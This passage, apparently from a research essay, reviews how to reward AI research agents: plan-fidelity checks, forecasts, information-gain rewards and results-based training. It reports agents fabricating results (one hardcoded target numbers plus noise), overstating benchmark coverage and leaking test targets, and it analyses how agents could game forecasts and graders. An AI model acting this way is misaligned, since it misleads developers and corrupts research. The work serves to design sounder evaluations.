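| Conditions have unequal seeds, training or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim goes beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are incomplete | 17 |
| Content of a run differs from the approved one | 16 |
| Results file doesn't match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
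| Data split and grouping are missing | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The models usually flagged contradictions between parts of a package, but hardly ever flagged the missing data split or results file. But they never labeled a faulty package sound. In the 40 cases where they didn't flag the fault, they abstained 32 times and returned no usable answer eight times. They also abstained on 63 of the 144 readings of sound packages.

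The comparison between rules and models is unfair because the checker had the approved study and used a rule written for the particular fault. Its perfect score is therefore hardly surprising. Waks and Glocker also made up the faults themselves, and there were only eight pairs.

The prompt told the models to abstain if a package didn't contain enough information, which probably explains part of the low counts for missing items. It also listed eight kinds of defect to look for, which match the eight planted faults, so the high counts may overstate how well the models detect faults. Waks and Glocker propose a comparison in which both sides get the same information, but have not run it. Until someone does, the argument from identical files supports contracts better than the experiment does.

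### Agent papers with and without their files

For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, three per agent on each of 13 topics. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. An automated reviewer was given only the manuscripts and scored them from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results, and two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

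| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with files | 4.51 | 4.60 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with a mismatch between plan and execution | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |

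When reviewers saw the files as well as the manuscripts, scores fell by 0.42 points for Codex's papers, 0.85 for Claude Code's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. But the reviewers had also changed, and the differences between them were much larger than these drops. As reviewers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69. Kimi Code's average was higher than any agent's papers had received from the manuscripts alone, so scores would have risen if it had been the only reviewer. To measure the effect of the files, the same reviewers would have to score each paper with and without them.

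The manual inspection is more convincing, because a number in a paper either matches the results file or doesn't. One Claude Code paper claimed to cover 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20. In one Kimi Code project, the agent had written the target results into the code and added random variation to them to produce its reported measurements. Neither problem would be obvious from the paper alone.

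The rate of mismatches between papers and files ranged from 5% to 77%, while the rate between plans and execution ranged only from 18% to 33%. Codex reported its work much more accurately than Claude Code did, but strayed from its plans about as often. Developers should therefore score honest reporting and faithful execution separately. The agents were instructed to carry out every planned step and to leave a note about any they had to skip, so they may have disclosed some of the mismatches with their plans.

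Reading the code is less informative than running it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares a project's plan with its code and then tries to reproduce the results. On 30 projects about the inner workings of language models, its verdicts on a yes/no checklist agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. When the agent had no code, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. This is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, partly because the restricted agent marked too many items as failed.

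The full version found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, and 51 they had missed. In one project, a measure reported as 0.66 came out as 0.72, and the agent found that the original figure used only some of the examples. The experts were three of the researchers themselves, and only one judged each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) went further and had a separate agent implement each of the 415 small experiments that six models proposed. The system then deleted the results and ran the code again on a new machine. Both runs produced a value in 407 cases, and in 403 of these the two values fell on the same side of the threshold fixed in the plan. Rerunning the code exposes a results file that an agent made up, but it doesn't expose numbers written into the code itself, as happened in the Kimi Code project.

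Checking the work still requires reading the code, and Kanke's study used three models as auditors to do this. In a test with ten planted defects, their majority vote caught eight and raised no false alarms on the ten originals. On the real experiments, however, pairs of auditors agreed little on whether the work followed the plan, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.09 to 0.32. Most experiments were sound, so two auditors could give the same verdict on nearly all of them and still disagree about which few to fail. Canceling an agent's reward based on a single auditor's verdict is therefore risky.

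### Recording an honest repair

Research software has bugs, so an agent will sometimes have good reason to change an approved plan. The four questions for judging a change in a human study apply here too. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) add a classification of what went wrong: crashes and similar software failures, plans that can't work, and errors in the measurement itself. They also record whether each repair came before or after data collection. Their examples come from three of their own preregistered studies, in which a language model proposed rules for scheduling production, paying workers and assigning tasks.

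The scheduling study crashed after producing 37 pairs of test problems. The plan required the software to replace any problem that the baseline method couldn't solve, but the code did this only for training problems, not held-out ones. The repair made the code follow the plan. The researchers also had to show that the 37 existing pairs were still valid. They checked that the baseline could solve each held-out problem, and published the check so that readers can rerun it.

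In the payment study, each of 20 workers had to receive at least 3 units, so any acceptable scheme would cost at least 60, but the budget was 50. Every proposal would have failed, and the study would have seemed to show that language models can't design payment schemes. A trial run exposed the problem before data collection, and the researchers raised the budget to 100.

The task-assignment study had the most dangerous bug. Its scoring code altered the data as it ran, and every proposed rule got the same score. Nothing crashed, so the full study would have produced a complete set of plausible but meaningless numbers. The researchers noticed the identical scores in a trial run, fixed the code and discarded the trial data.

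For each repair, an append-only log records what broke, what changed and why, and how the change affects any data already collected. The scheduling study's repair is logged as "a crash fix, not a criteria change". After data collection starts, nobody may change the success criteria, thresholds or scoring rule. If the scoring turns out to be wrong after that, a check like the one on the 37 pairs can't make the existing measurements usable.

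The sample is small, and the researchers audited themselves. They also admit that their rules don't cover how to choose a new value. Any budget of 60 or more would have made the payment study possible, but a larger one makes the task easier. An agent could use a real bug as an excuse to make its study easier, so the grader should approve both the need for a repair and the new value.

Automated checks can also miss a measurement error after the study has started. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports studies that Claude agents ran under a researcher's direction, most of them preregistered, with numbered amendments recording what was known at the time of each planned change. One study examined the wrong program for 384 readings, and every automated check passed because the checks confirmed only that the program was the same in all conditions. The agent found the mistake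 when it read some of the material and noticed that a program returned exactly the answers its tests were supposed to reject.

### Faithful studies that teach little or mislead

An agent can raise its fidelity score by planning less. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent rewarded for claims that pass the contract's checks could propose narrow studies that are trivially easy to complete. Codex may show this pattern, although nobody rewarded it for fidelity. Its papers rarely contradicted their files, but it planned about half as many experiments as Claude Code, and Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of its papers to have too little evidence.

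Even a valid experiment that follows its plan may not answer the research question. In Kanke's study, auditors judged experiments proposed by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, faithful and valid as often as those proposed by GPT-6.1 Sol. But reviewers found that only 38% of Luna's faithful and valid experiments gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

A study can follow its proposal and still reach a false conclusion. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, compared two AI models from different companies at writing tests that catch software bugs. He fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance and had software enforce them. An early analysis found a difference between the models with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The difference was almost entirely an artefact, because a limit on output length had silently cut off the wordier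 model's replies. With the limit corrected, the experiment found no significant difference.

The plan was also flawed because each condition began with its own randomly generated set of tests, so the comparison partly depended on which condition had the luckier start. Otterson preregistered a second experiment in which both models began from the same tests. This time, the model from the other company caught 18 percentage points more of the remaining bugs (95% interval 4 to 35), though much of the gap came from a single run.

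A checker comparing the plan with the runs would probably have missed both problems, since the length limit was hidden in the surrounding software and the uneven start was part of the plan. Critical reviews of the finished analysis and the manuscript found them.

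## Using forecasts to reward informative findings

A results-independent reward is the same whether an agent overturns an accepted view or confirms it. The economists Frankel and Kasy (2022) make the strongest objection in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, where they treat research as a guide to decisions. They write that journals would ideally publish everything, but because readers have limited attention, a journal that has to choose should favour the results that change what readers do.

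### Why surprising results may deserve priority

Suppose a government pays a subsidy equal to the expected benefit of a programme. It expects a benefit of 10, with a standard deviation of 4, and a new study has a standard error of 4. The study is as precise as the government's prior belief, so the updated belief lies halfway between 10 and the study's estimate, X. Suppose also that an article is worth readers' attention only if it moves the subsidy by at least 2. By Frankel and Kasy's formula, the journal should publish if

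|X − 10| ≥ (1 + 4²/4²) × 2 = 4

or in other words if the estimate is below 6 or above 14. This is not the same as favouring significant results. An estimate of 11 is significantly different from zero, but the journal should reject it because the subsidy would barely change. An estimate of 5 is not significant, and the journal should publish it.

The rule also depends on the decision the research informs. In the American Economic Association's article *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), Frankel contrasts tax rates with laws. A tax rate can be too high or too low, so surprises in both directions are useful. If a government is considering a law but doesn't currently plan to pass it, only a surprisingly good result can change its mind.

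Selecting surprising results misleads readers who take the published numbers at face value. In this example, if the programme's true benefit is 14, the published estimates will average about 16.6. Frankel and Kasy prove that the usual estimates stay unbiased only if the chance of publication doesn't depend on the estimate. A journal can still select for precision without biasing them, because a study's standard error is unrelated to the direction of its result. In the example, the best such rule is to publish every study with a standard error below about 6.9. For studies with a standard error of 4, this rule gives about three quarters of the net benefit of selecting by result.

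Null results are also more valuable when more studies will follow. A precise null result published today makes it less likely that a noisy study next year will mislead the government. This benefit disappears if the later study is precise enough to settle the question by itself, or so noisy that nobody would act on it.

### What changes when researchers respond

Frankel and Kasy's main model leaves out researchers' incentives, which Jagadeesan and Viviano (2024) add in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*. In their model, a researcher carries out a study only if the chance of publication is high enough to cover the cost. With its cutoff of 4, the journal in the subsidy example would publish about 48% of studies. If a study costs the researcher 70% of what a publication is worth, nobody will run it until the journal lowers the cutoff to about 2.2. The journal then has to publish results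 that hardly change the subsidy, and it may do better to encourage a cheaper, less accurate study.

Jagadeesan and Viviano then let researchers in their model bias a finding, with a penalty that grows with the size of the bias. Under a fixed cutoff for publication, a researcher whose estimate falls just short will push it over. The best rule in their model raises the cutoff for guaranteed publication and publishes findings just below it at random, with a higher chance for more surprising ones. This rule still allows a little manipulation. They conclude that judging studies on design alone, as registered reports do, would stop manipulation but give too much attention to results that change no decision.

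This conclusion is less of a threat to results-independent rewards than it seems, because the best rule depends on how much a researcher loses by manipulating an estimate. If the loss is half the value of a publication for each unit of bias, the lottery covers two units below the cutoff. If it is a hundredth, the lottery covers a hundred units, and the chance of publication changes by only one percentage point per unit. The smaller the loss, the less the best rule depends on the result. An agent's loss is likely to be close to the bottom of this range unless the developer has good checks on its conduct.

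Jagadeesan and Viviano also suggest a registry that rewards researchers for unsurprising results without taking up readers' attention. In the example, the 70% study becomes worth running if a registry entry is worth about 0.42 of a publication. Jagadeesan and Viviano leave manipulation out of this part of the model, but a surprising result would still earn 0.58 more, which gives researchers a reason to manipulate their results. Making the two rewards equal would remove that reason.

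Publication gives human scientists both readers and a reward, so it is hard to change one without the other. A developer can separate them by archiving every result, showing people the surprising ones, and rewarding the agent by a rule that doesn't depend on the result. This largely answers Frankel and Kasy's objection, since their argument is about where readers should look, not how researchers should be rewarded.

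### Paying for the expected gain

If every sound study earned the same reward, an agent could still get by on studies whose results were predictable. To reward informative studies more, the developer needs to know how uncertain the answer was beforehand, and forecasts can provide that information.

If forecasters give a hypothesis a probability p of being true, the usual measure of their uncertainty, in bits, is

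H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Expected information gain is the uncertainty before the study minus the average uncertainty after it. A decisive test leaves no uncertainty, so its expected gain is H(p), which is 1 bit for a 50:50 question and about 0.29 bits when one answer has a 95% chance.

A developer could instead reward realised surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability that forecasters gave to the answer the study produced. An honest agent would earn the same reward on average under either scheme, but the two schemes create very different incentives to be dishonest.

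| Forecast | Expected gain, in bits | Surprise if the likely answer comes out | Surprise if the unlikely answer comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80:20 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 95:5 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 4.32 |
| 99:1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

Suppose an agent tests hypotheses that each have a 5% chance of being true, and tries up to 20 independent analyses on each. It will report the unlikely answer about two thirds of the time. If the grader believes these reports, a reward for surprise gives the agent about 2.9 bits per study, ten times what an honest agent would get. A reward for the expected gain is 0.29 bits whatever the agent reports, and the agent could more than triple it by asking an open question.

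Discovery agents could also earn a reward for Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a result moves a set of beliefs:

surprise = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Averaged over the results an experiment might produce, this equals the expected information gain. It treats doubtful evidence more sensibly than the face-value payment does. Take a hypothesis with a 5% chance of being true, and a test with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A positive result raises the probability only to 49%, which is worth 1.14 bits. But a null result is worth 0.05, so a positive one still earns about 24 times as much.

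About half of those positive results would be false even if every agent were honest. Eva Vivalt, an economist who studies forecasting, writes in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* (The Conversation) that when a result surprises experts, the study may be flawed. A surprising result is therefore a good reason to fund a replication, but not to reward the agent that found it.

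Expected information gain also rewards statistical power, while rewarding null and positive results equally does not. For a hypothesis that is equally likely to be true or false, a test with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate has an expected gain of 0.62 bits. At 36% power, which is typical of psychology, the expected gain is 0.12 bits. An agent that plans the low-power study and reports a null result would therefore receive about a fifth of the reward of one that plans the high-power study.

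Some agents already use expected information gain to choose their experiments. The system in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) keeps several hypotheses and picks experiments using both expected information gain and how well the evidence supports each hypothesis. The main competing method picks experiments where the hypotheses' predictions disagree. Both work on simulated scientific problems, where experiments are easy to run and nobody has an incentive to distort the result.

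Bits don't measure importance, however. Learning whether a coin in a drawer lies heads up is worth one bit if the odds are 50:50. Vivalt suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* that researchers look for studies with the most uncertainty or the best chance of changing a policy decision. A developer could multiply the expected gain in bits by the plan's importance score. The developer should also pool the forecasts before measuring uncertainty. In Gross and Bergstrom's Mars example, the scientists disagree but each is certain, so each expects to learn nothing. The pooled forecast is 70:30, which makes the experiment worth 0.88 bits.

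### Getting honest forecasts

Using forecasts this way works only if forecasters report what they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's score depends on the stated probability and the outcome, and honesty gives the highest expected score. One example is the logarithmic score, which is log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose a forecaster believes a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true. Under the logarithmic score, her expected score is −0.88 if she says 70%, −1.00 if she says 50%, and −1.10 if she says 90%. A simpler rule that scores her by the probability she gave to the actual outcome is not proper, because she would expect 0.58 from an honest answer and 0.70 from claiming to be certain.

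### How well people predict results

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and others to forecast how 15 incentives and psychological nudges would affect people's effort on a task. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. More cited or more senior academics were no more accurate than other academics. Experts as a group were more accurate than non-experts, but no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness.

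This was a single experiment, and its success encouraged economists to collect forecasts more widely. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies and invite predictions before the results are known, lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again quite predictive, but forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

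A developer should therefore average many forecasts, choose forecasters by track record instead of reputation, and correct for optimism, which can make a nearly settled question look open. If forecasters give a 50% chance to hypotheses that succeed 20% of the time, the developer gives a reward of 1 bit for questions worth 0.72 bits.

Experts' optimism can also be hard to correct. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters overestimated the treatment's effect, and information about a pilot did not change their forecasts. Those who called themselves experts in the area were particularly resistant to news that the treatment didn't work.

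### Forecasts don't remove the null-result penalty

Advocates of forecasting also hoped it would make null results easier to publish. *Predict science to improve science* (2019) recommends comparing a result with experts' average prediction instead of with zero. If experts expected a large effect and the study found none, the null result would be informative.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, tested this on 480 economists. Each economist read four descriptions of studies, based loosely on real ones, and estimated the chance that a named journal would publish each study. In one study, researchers gave $8,000 to students from low-income families and measured how many completed a degree. Half the economists read that completion rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the other half read that it rose by 1.1 points. Both versions had a standard error of 2.9 points,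 so they were equally precise, but only the first result was statistically significant.

The economists judged studies with null results 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a relative drop of about a quarter. They also rated these studies lower on quality and importance. Editors applied about the same penalty as PhD students.

Some descriptions included an expert forecast. When the experts had predicted a null result, the penalty for a null result didn't change detectably. When they had predicted an effect, the penalty grew by 6.3 points. This is the opposite of what the advocates hoped for and of Frankel and Kasy's rule, under which a surprising null result is worth more than an expected one.

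The estimates for the forecasts are fairly imprecise, and the difference between the two kinds of forecast is not quite significant (p = 0.073). Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part. They were also predicting what journals would do, which may differ from what they would do as editors. But a second experiment suggests that misjudgment is part of the problem. Among 95 PhD students and early-career researchers, those who saw a null result rated the estimate as much less precise, even though the stated standard error was the same.

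Showing forecasts to a reviewer who also sees the result therefore seems unlikely to make the review fair. The forecast has to determine the payment before the result exists. A journal could do this too. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) collected predictions of the results of three registered reports that the *Journal of Development Economics* had already accepted in principle.

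### Language models as forecasters

An agent can propose studies far faster than people can forecast them, so a developer will probably want language models to do most of the forecasting. In mid-2025, they were bad at it without special preparation. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with help searching the literature.

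Models have since improved, and giving them relevant experience helps. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), researchers at Amazon and several universities used records of more than 2,600 machine-learning experiments. When models could draw on lessons from past experiments in the same research setting, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of new experiments rose by 0.27. These lessons could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

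*TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models predict the score of a machine-learning experiment from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. Current models had closed half the gap between the error of a crude baseline, which predicts the last score again, and the error that no forecaster could avoid. Extrapolating the trend suggests that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. That is a long extrapolation, but closing half the gap is already enough to identify many experiments whose results are predictable.

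Most of this work uses forecasts to find ideas that will succeed rather than ideas that would be informative to test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) shows that small models trained on past comparisons can match or beat much larger ones at picking the better of two ideas. It proposes using these forecasters as reward models for research agents but hasn't tested how well they work in practice. An agent rewarded for predicted success would receive 0.95 for an idea with a 95% chance of working and 0.50 for a toss-up. If it were rewarded for expected information gain, measured in bits, it would receive 0.29 for the first idea and 1 for the toss-up.

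The forecasts must also give probabilities for the whole range of results, because the developer needs these to calculate the expected gain. The forecasting prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead asks for the median gain from an experiment. A median of zero could mean that the forecaster is sure nothing will happen, or that a large gain and a large loss are equally likely. The prompt does include an instruction worth copying, which forbids the model to infer a result from the order of the experiments, from omissions, or from the possibility that someone has already run the experiment.

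### How agents can game forecasts

If the agent supplies the prior itself, it can describe a 95:5 question as 50:50 and receive 1 bit instead of 0.29. A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this if the same agent is also rewarded for the expected gain. Suppose the developer adds the logarithmic score to the expected gain. An honest agent expects a total reward of 0.29 − 0.29 = 0. If it claims the odds are 80:20, it expects 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30. The scoring rule alone would elicit an honest forecast, but the reward for uncertainty gives the agent an incentive to shift its forecast towards 50:50.

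Scoring the agent's forecast also makes its reward depend on the result, so the agent could earn more by making its own prediction come true. The forecasts should therefore come from people or models that don't run the experiment and gain nothing from its approval.

Independent forecasters can misreport too if their forecasts decide which studies go ahead. A logarithmic score is never above zero, so a forecaster loses points on almost every study that runs. The forecaster can give 99:1 odds on an open question to get the plan rejected and avoid being scored. The developer can prevent this by running a random sample of plans regardless of the forecasts and scoring forecasters only on those.

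An agent can also influence honest forecasters by how it writes the proposal. It might leave out an earlier study that settled the question, so forecasters should search the literature themselves. The developer, not the agent, should design the answer form. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt found that forecasts of the three registered reports were mostly robust to changes in the form, but forecasters gave higher predictions when the slider covered a wider range.

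Noise offers another way to cheat, because an experiment can be hard to predict without being informative. If an agent decides the outcome by tossing a coin, forecasters will rightly give 50:50 odds, and a grader that pays for uncertainty about the *result* will pay 1 bit for nothing. The equivalent formula

expected gain = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty about the result if the answer were known

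gives 1 − 1 = 0 for the coin. To use it, the developer has to ask forecasters how likely a positive result would be if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false.

Payment for surprise is even more vulnerable to noise. In the subsidy example, a study with a standard error of 16 would miss the true benefit by 16 or more about a third of the time, and a grader that ignored the noise would reward the miss as a major finding. With correct updating, an estimate 16 above the expected benefit would move the subsidy by less than 1, but only if the agent reported the standard error honestly. An agent could also inflate the expected gain by understating the noise, which makes its study look more informative. The developer should measure the noise independently of the agent, for example from repeated runs of the baseline.

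Errors that the forecasters share with the agent are the hardest to deal with. Averaging removes independent errors but not common ones. If n forecasters have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

variance of one forecaster's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the typical error by 90% if the forecasters' errors are independent, but by only about 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A hundred copies of one language model may be closer to the second case. If the agent runs on the same model, it shares the forecasters' errors and may never propose a study that would expose them, because the agent and the forecasters all treat the question as settled.

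Training could also teach the agent to seek out questions that its forecasters wrongly consider open. A developer can look for this in the forecasters' track record. Among questions they rated 50:50, about half the hypotheses should turn out to be true. If 95 out of 100 turn out false, the agent has been receiving a full bit of reward for questions that were nearly settled. The developer can then correct future forecasts without changing the rewards for finished studies.

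The same check works before deployment, as long as the forecasters haven't seen the results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests how well language models predict the outcome of training runs, fixed its main test sets of 450 runs before evaluating any model. A developer could likewise set aside completed experiments and choose forecasters, including some people, whose errors differ from the agent's.

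## Whether agents improve when their ideas need not work

Marks for a plan and forecasts of its outcome are both guesses, and the obvious way to learn whether an idea is good is to try it. Suppose the true values of 100 ideas follow a bell curve. A developer who tests them all accurately and keeps the best gets an idea about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the developer instead picks the idea with the highest forecast, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values, the advantage falls to about 0.75 standard deviations. The ideation–execution study suggests that human reviewers' forecasts may be no more accurate than that.

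This is a good reason to run experiments, but it doesn't mean the developer has to reward the agent based on the results. The developer could run all 100, keep the best idea, and give the agent the same reward for each. The objection is that an agent that gains nothing from being right may never learn to have better ideas, and may not bother to try.

### When failure could mean bad luck or no effort

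Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), turn the worry about effort into a mathematical model. Each scientist chooses how risky a project to take on, r, and how hard to work on it, e, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The scientific community sees neither choice. It sees only what the scientist publishes, and hands out jobs, money and prestige on that basis. In their main numerical example,

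chance of a publishable result = e × (1 − r)

average value of a publishable result = r

expected value of the project = e × r × (1 − r)

The expected value is highest, at 0.25, when scientists work as hard as they can (e = 1) on projects with a 50% chance of failure (r = 0.5).

If the community paid everyone the same, nobody would have a reason to work, because effort is tiring and the community can't see it. So it has to pay more for a publication than for a failure. But hard-working scientists with risky projects also fail often, and the community can't tell them apart from lazy ones, so the extra pay for publishing discourages risk. The community could offset this by paying far more for major discoveries, but scientists' incomes would then depend heavily on luck, which they dislike. The scheme they prefer yields 0.203 per project, about 19% less than the maximum.

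If the scientific community can see effort, it does best to pay a flat wage to every scientist who does the agreed work, whatever the results. Scientists then have no reason to avoid risk, and output per unit of effort is as high as it can be. This is true even if nobody can see how risky each project is.

A developer can log everything a research agent does, but that doesn't make results-independent rewards ideal, because logs record activity rather than effort. "Effort" in the model means whatever improves the odds of a good result, and an agent can use up its whole budget on pointless runs. Kirgis and colleagues had full logs of the agent that gave up after 14 hours, and their team still disagreed about whether this was a kind of gaming.

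The model also assumes that scientists have a livelihood to protect, which agents don't, so the case against rewarding results is weaker for agents. If the community in the example paid scientists exactly what their results were worth, they would protect their incomes by choosing projects with a one-in-three chance of failure, and output would be 0.222. An agent that cared only about its average reward would choose projects with an even chance of failure (r = 0.5), and output would be 0.25. In this model, then, a developer could reward an agent by results without reducing its output.

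The model leaves out cheating, however. Its scientists can be lazy or timid, but they can't p-hack or make up a result. Research agents can do both, and they are less prone to laziness or timidity. The case for ignoring their results therefore depends mostly on how easily they can manipulate those results, and Gross and Bergstrom's argument about risk adds little to that case.

(The model is also a simplification for humans. It treats all scientists as identical and gives each a single project, and Gross and Bergstrom prove that risk-taking falls only for the case in which effort affects the chance of publishing and not the value of what gets published.)

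### Rewarding ideas for how well they run

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested the effect of a reward that depends entirely on results. They built a system that takes an idea in plain language, has a language model write the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. The system worked on two problems.

In the nanoGPT environment, the ideas had to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes. The score was 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. In the GRPO environment, the ideas had to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method used here to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. The score was the highest accuracy the model reached on validation problems during training. In both environments, an idea scored 0 if its code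 failed to run.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning to propose ideas that score well. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in the GRPO environment and from 0.194 to 0.246 in the nanoGPT environment. But the best idea in each round did not improve in either environment, and the best idea usually matters more in research than the average one.

The model had learned to keep proposing the same two simple changes: replacing one standard normalization layer with another, or averaging recent versions of a model's weights. These made up 51 of its 128 proposals in the first nanoGPT round and 119 of 128 by the end. Its reasoning before each answer also got shorter. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

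The scoring rule probably explains much of this. In the nanoGPT environment, an idea that runs but changes nothing scores 1/3.255 ≈ 0.307. The best idea found there, in a separate experiment, reached a loss of 3.1407 and would score 0.318. It would need a more than 96% chance of running to score higher on average than the idea that runs but changes nothing. In the GRPO environment, where the baseline is 48.0% and the best idea reached 69.4%, the best idea would need only a 69% chance.

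Even after training, the average scores were below what the unmodified code would have earned, because so many ideas scored zero. In the nanoGPT environment, the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%, which could account for the whole gain even if every idea that ran had only matched the baseline. The model may have learned more about writing proposals that don't crash than about improving language models.

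Proposals from other models show why a reward for the average score favours safe ideas. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas from three stronger models into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed a new algorithm. These are the validation losses in the nanoGPT environment, where lower is better:

| Model | Settings only, average | Settings only, best | New algorithm, average | New algorithm, best |
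|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Changing the settings gave a better average with all three models, but the best idea was a new algorithm for two of the models, and the two approaches tied on the third model.

A score of 0 is also ambiguous because it can come from a bug rather than a bad idea, much as a failure can come from laziness in Gross and Bergstrom's account. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas in the GRPO environment, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. So with GPT-5 as the implementer, half of the ideas that could have earned a reward would have earned nothing.

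Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the GRPO environment. They showed the model earlier ideas and their scores, rewarded it for longer answers, and penalized it for repeating ideas from the previous round. The length reward kept the reasoning long, and the repetition penalty kept the ideas varied. None of the three clearly improved the scores, and the researchers stopped these runs early.

### Showing the agent its results without training on them

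Evolutionary search, which left the model's weights unchanged, did better. In each round, the system gave the model some earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants that combined their strengths. It also showed the model a random selection of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. It split its requests evenly between the two kinds at first, then gradually shifted towards variants.

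Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy in the GRPO environment from 48.0% to 69.4%. In the nanoGPT environment, it cut the time to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human entry in a public contest takes 2.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet found the 69.4% solution within the first few rounds by simplifying the method and tuning its settings. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may keep finding better ideas for longer.

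The best evidence that agents need to see results comes from a smaller comparison. Si and colleagues had GPT-5 propose 240 ideas for the nanoGPT environment, either independently or in three rounds, seeing each round's results before starting the next. The version that saw results found clearly better ideas with the same number of experiments. The comparison covers only one model on one problem, but the result isn't surprising, since a human researcher who never learned how experiments turned out would also struggle.

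We can't conclude that search beats reinforcement learning in general, because the search used much stronger models. The 69.4% is also probably too high, because it is the best result from several hundred ideas, each scored at its highest point during training, and Si and colleagues did not check it on fresh data. The best student in a Stanford class reached 68.8% on the same problem, a gap too small to mean much.

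Showing an agent its results can also lead it to game them. Wen and colleagues' agents were shown their scores only as feedback, not rewarded for them, and still found ways to inflate them. In early versions of the nanoGPT environment, agents several times changed the model's architecture in a way that let the model see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers blocked this by making the final test reveal one word at a time. A developer who shows an agent its results therefore needs the same protections as one who rewards the agent for them, including fresh data for the final test.

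Neither experiment tested a reward that ignored results. Goel and colleagues trained a model with a rubric reward that did ignore them, and experts preferred the resulting plans, but nobody carried out those plans. A rubric reward might also lead a model to repeat a few safe plans, since training with it also maximizes the average score. Settling the question would require training the same model with each kind of reward and counting the findings that hold up on new data.

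### Faraday

Some rewards depend on both an agent's results and its conduct. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers. Faraday has 27 billion parameters and delegates programming to Codex, a coding agent running on a much larger model. For each task, Faraday gets a paper with one figure removed. It has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to run an experiment that reproduces the figure, on a smaller scale if necessary.

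A judge, also a coding agent, inspects the code and logs and compares the new figure with the original. It gives five marks between 0 and 1, and the reward is their average:

- how closely the figure matches the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

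Two fifths of the reward therefore depend on the result.

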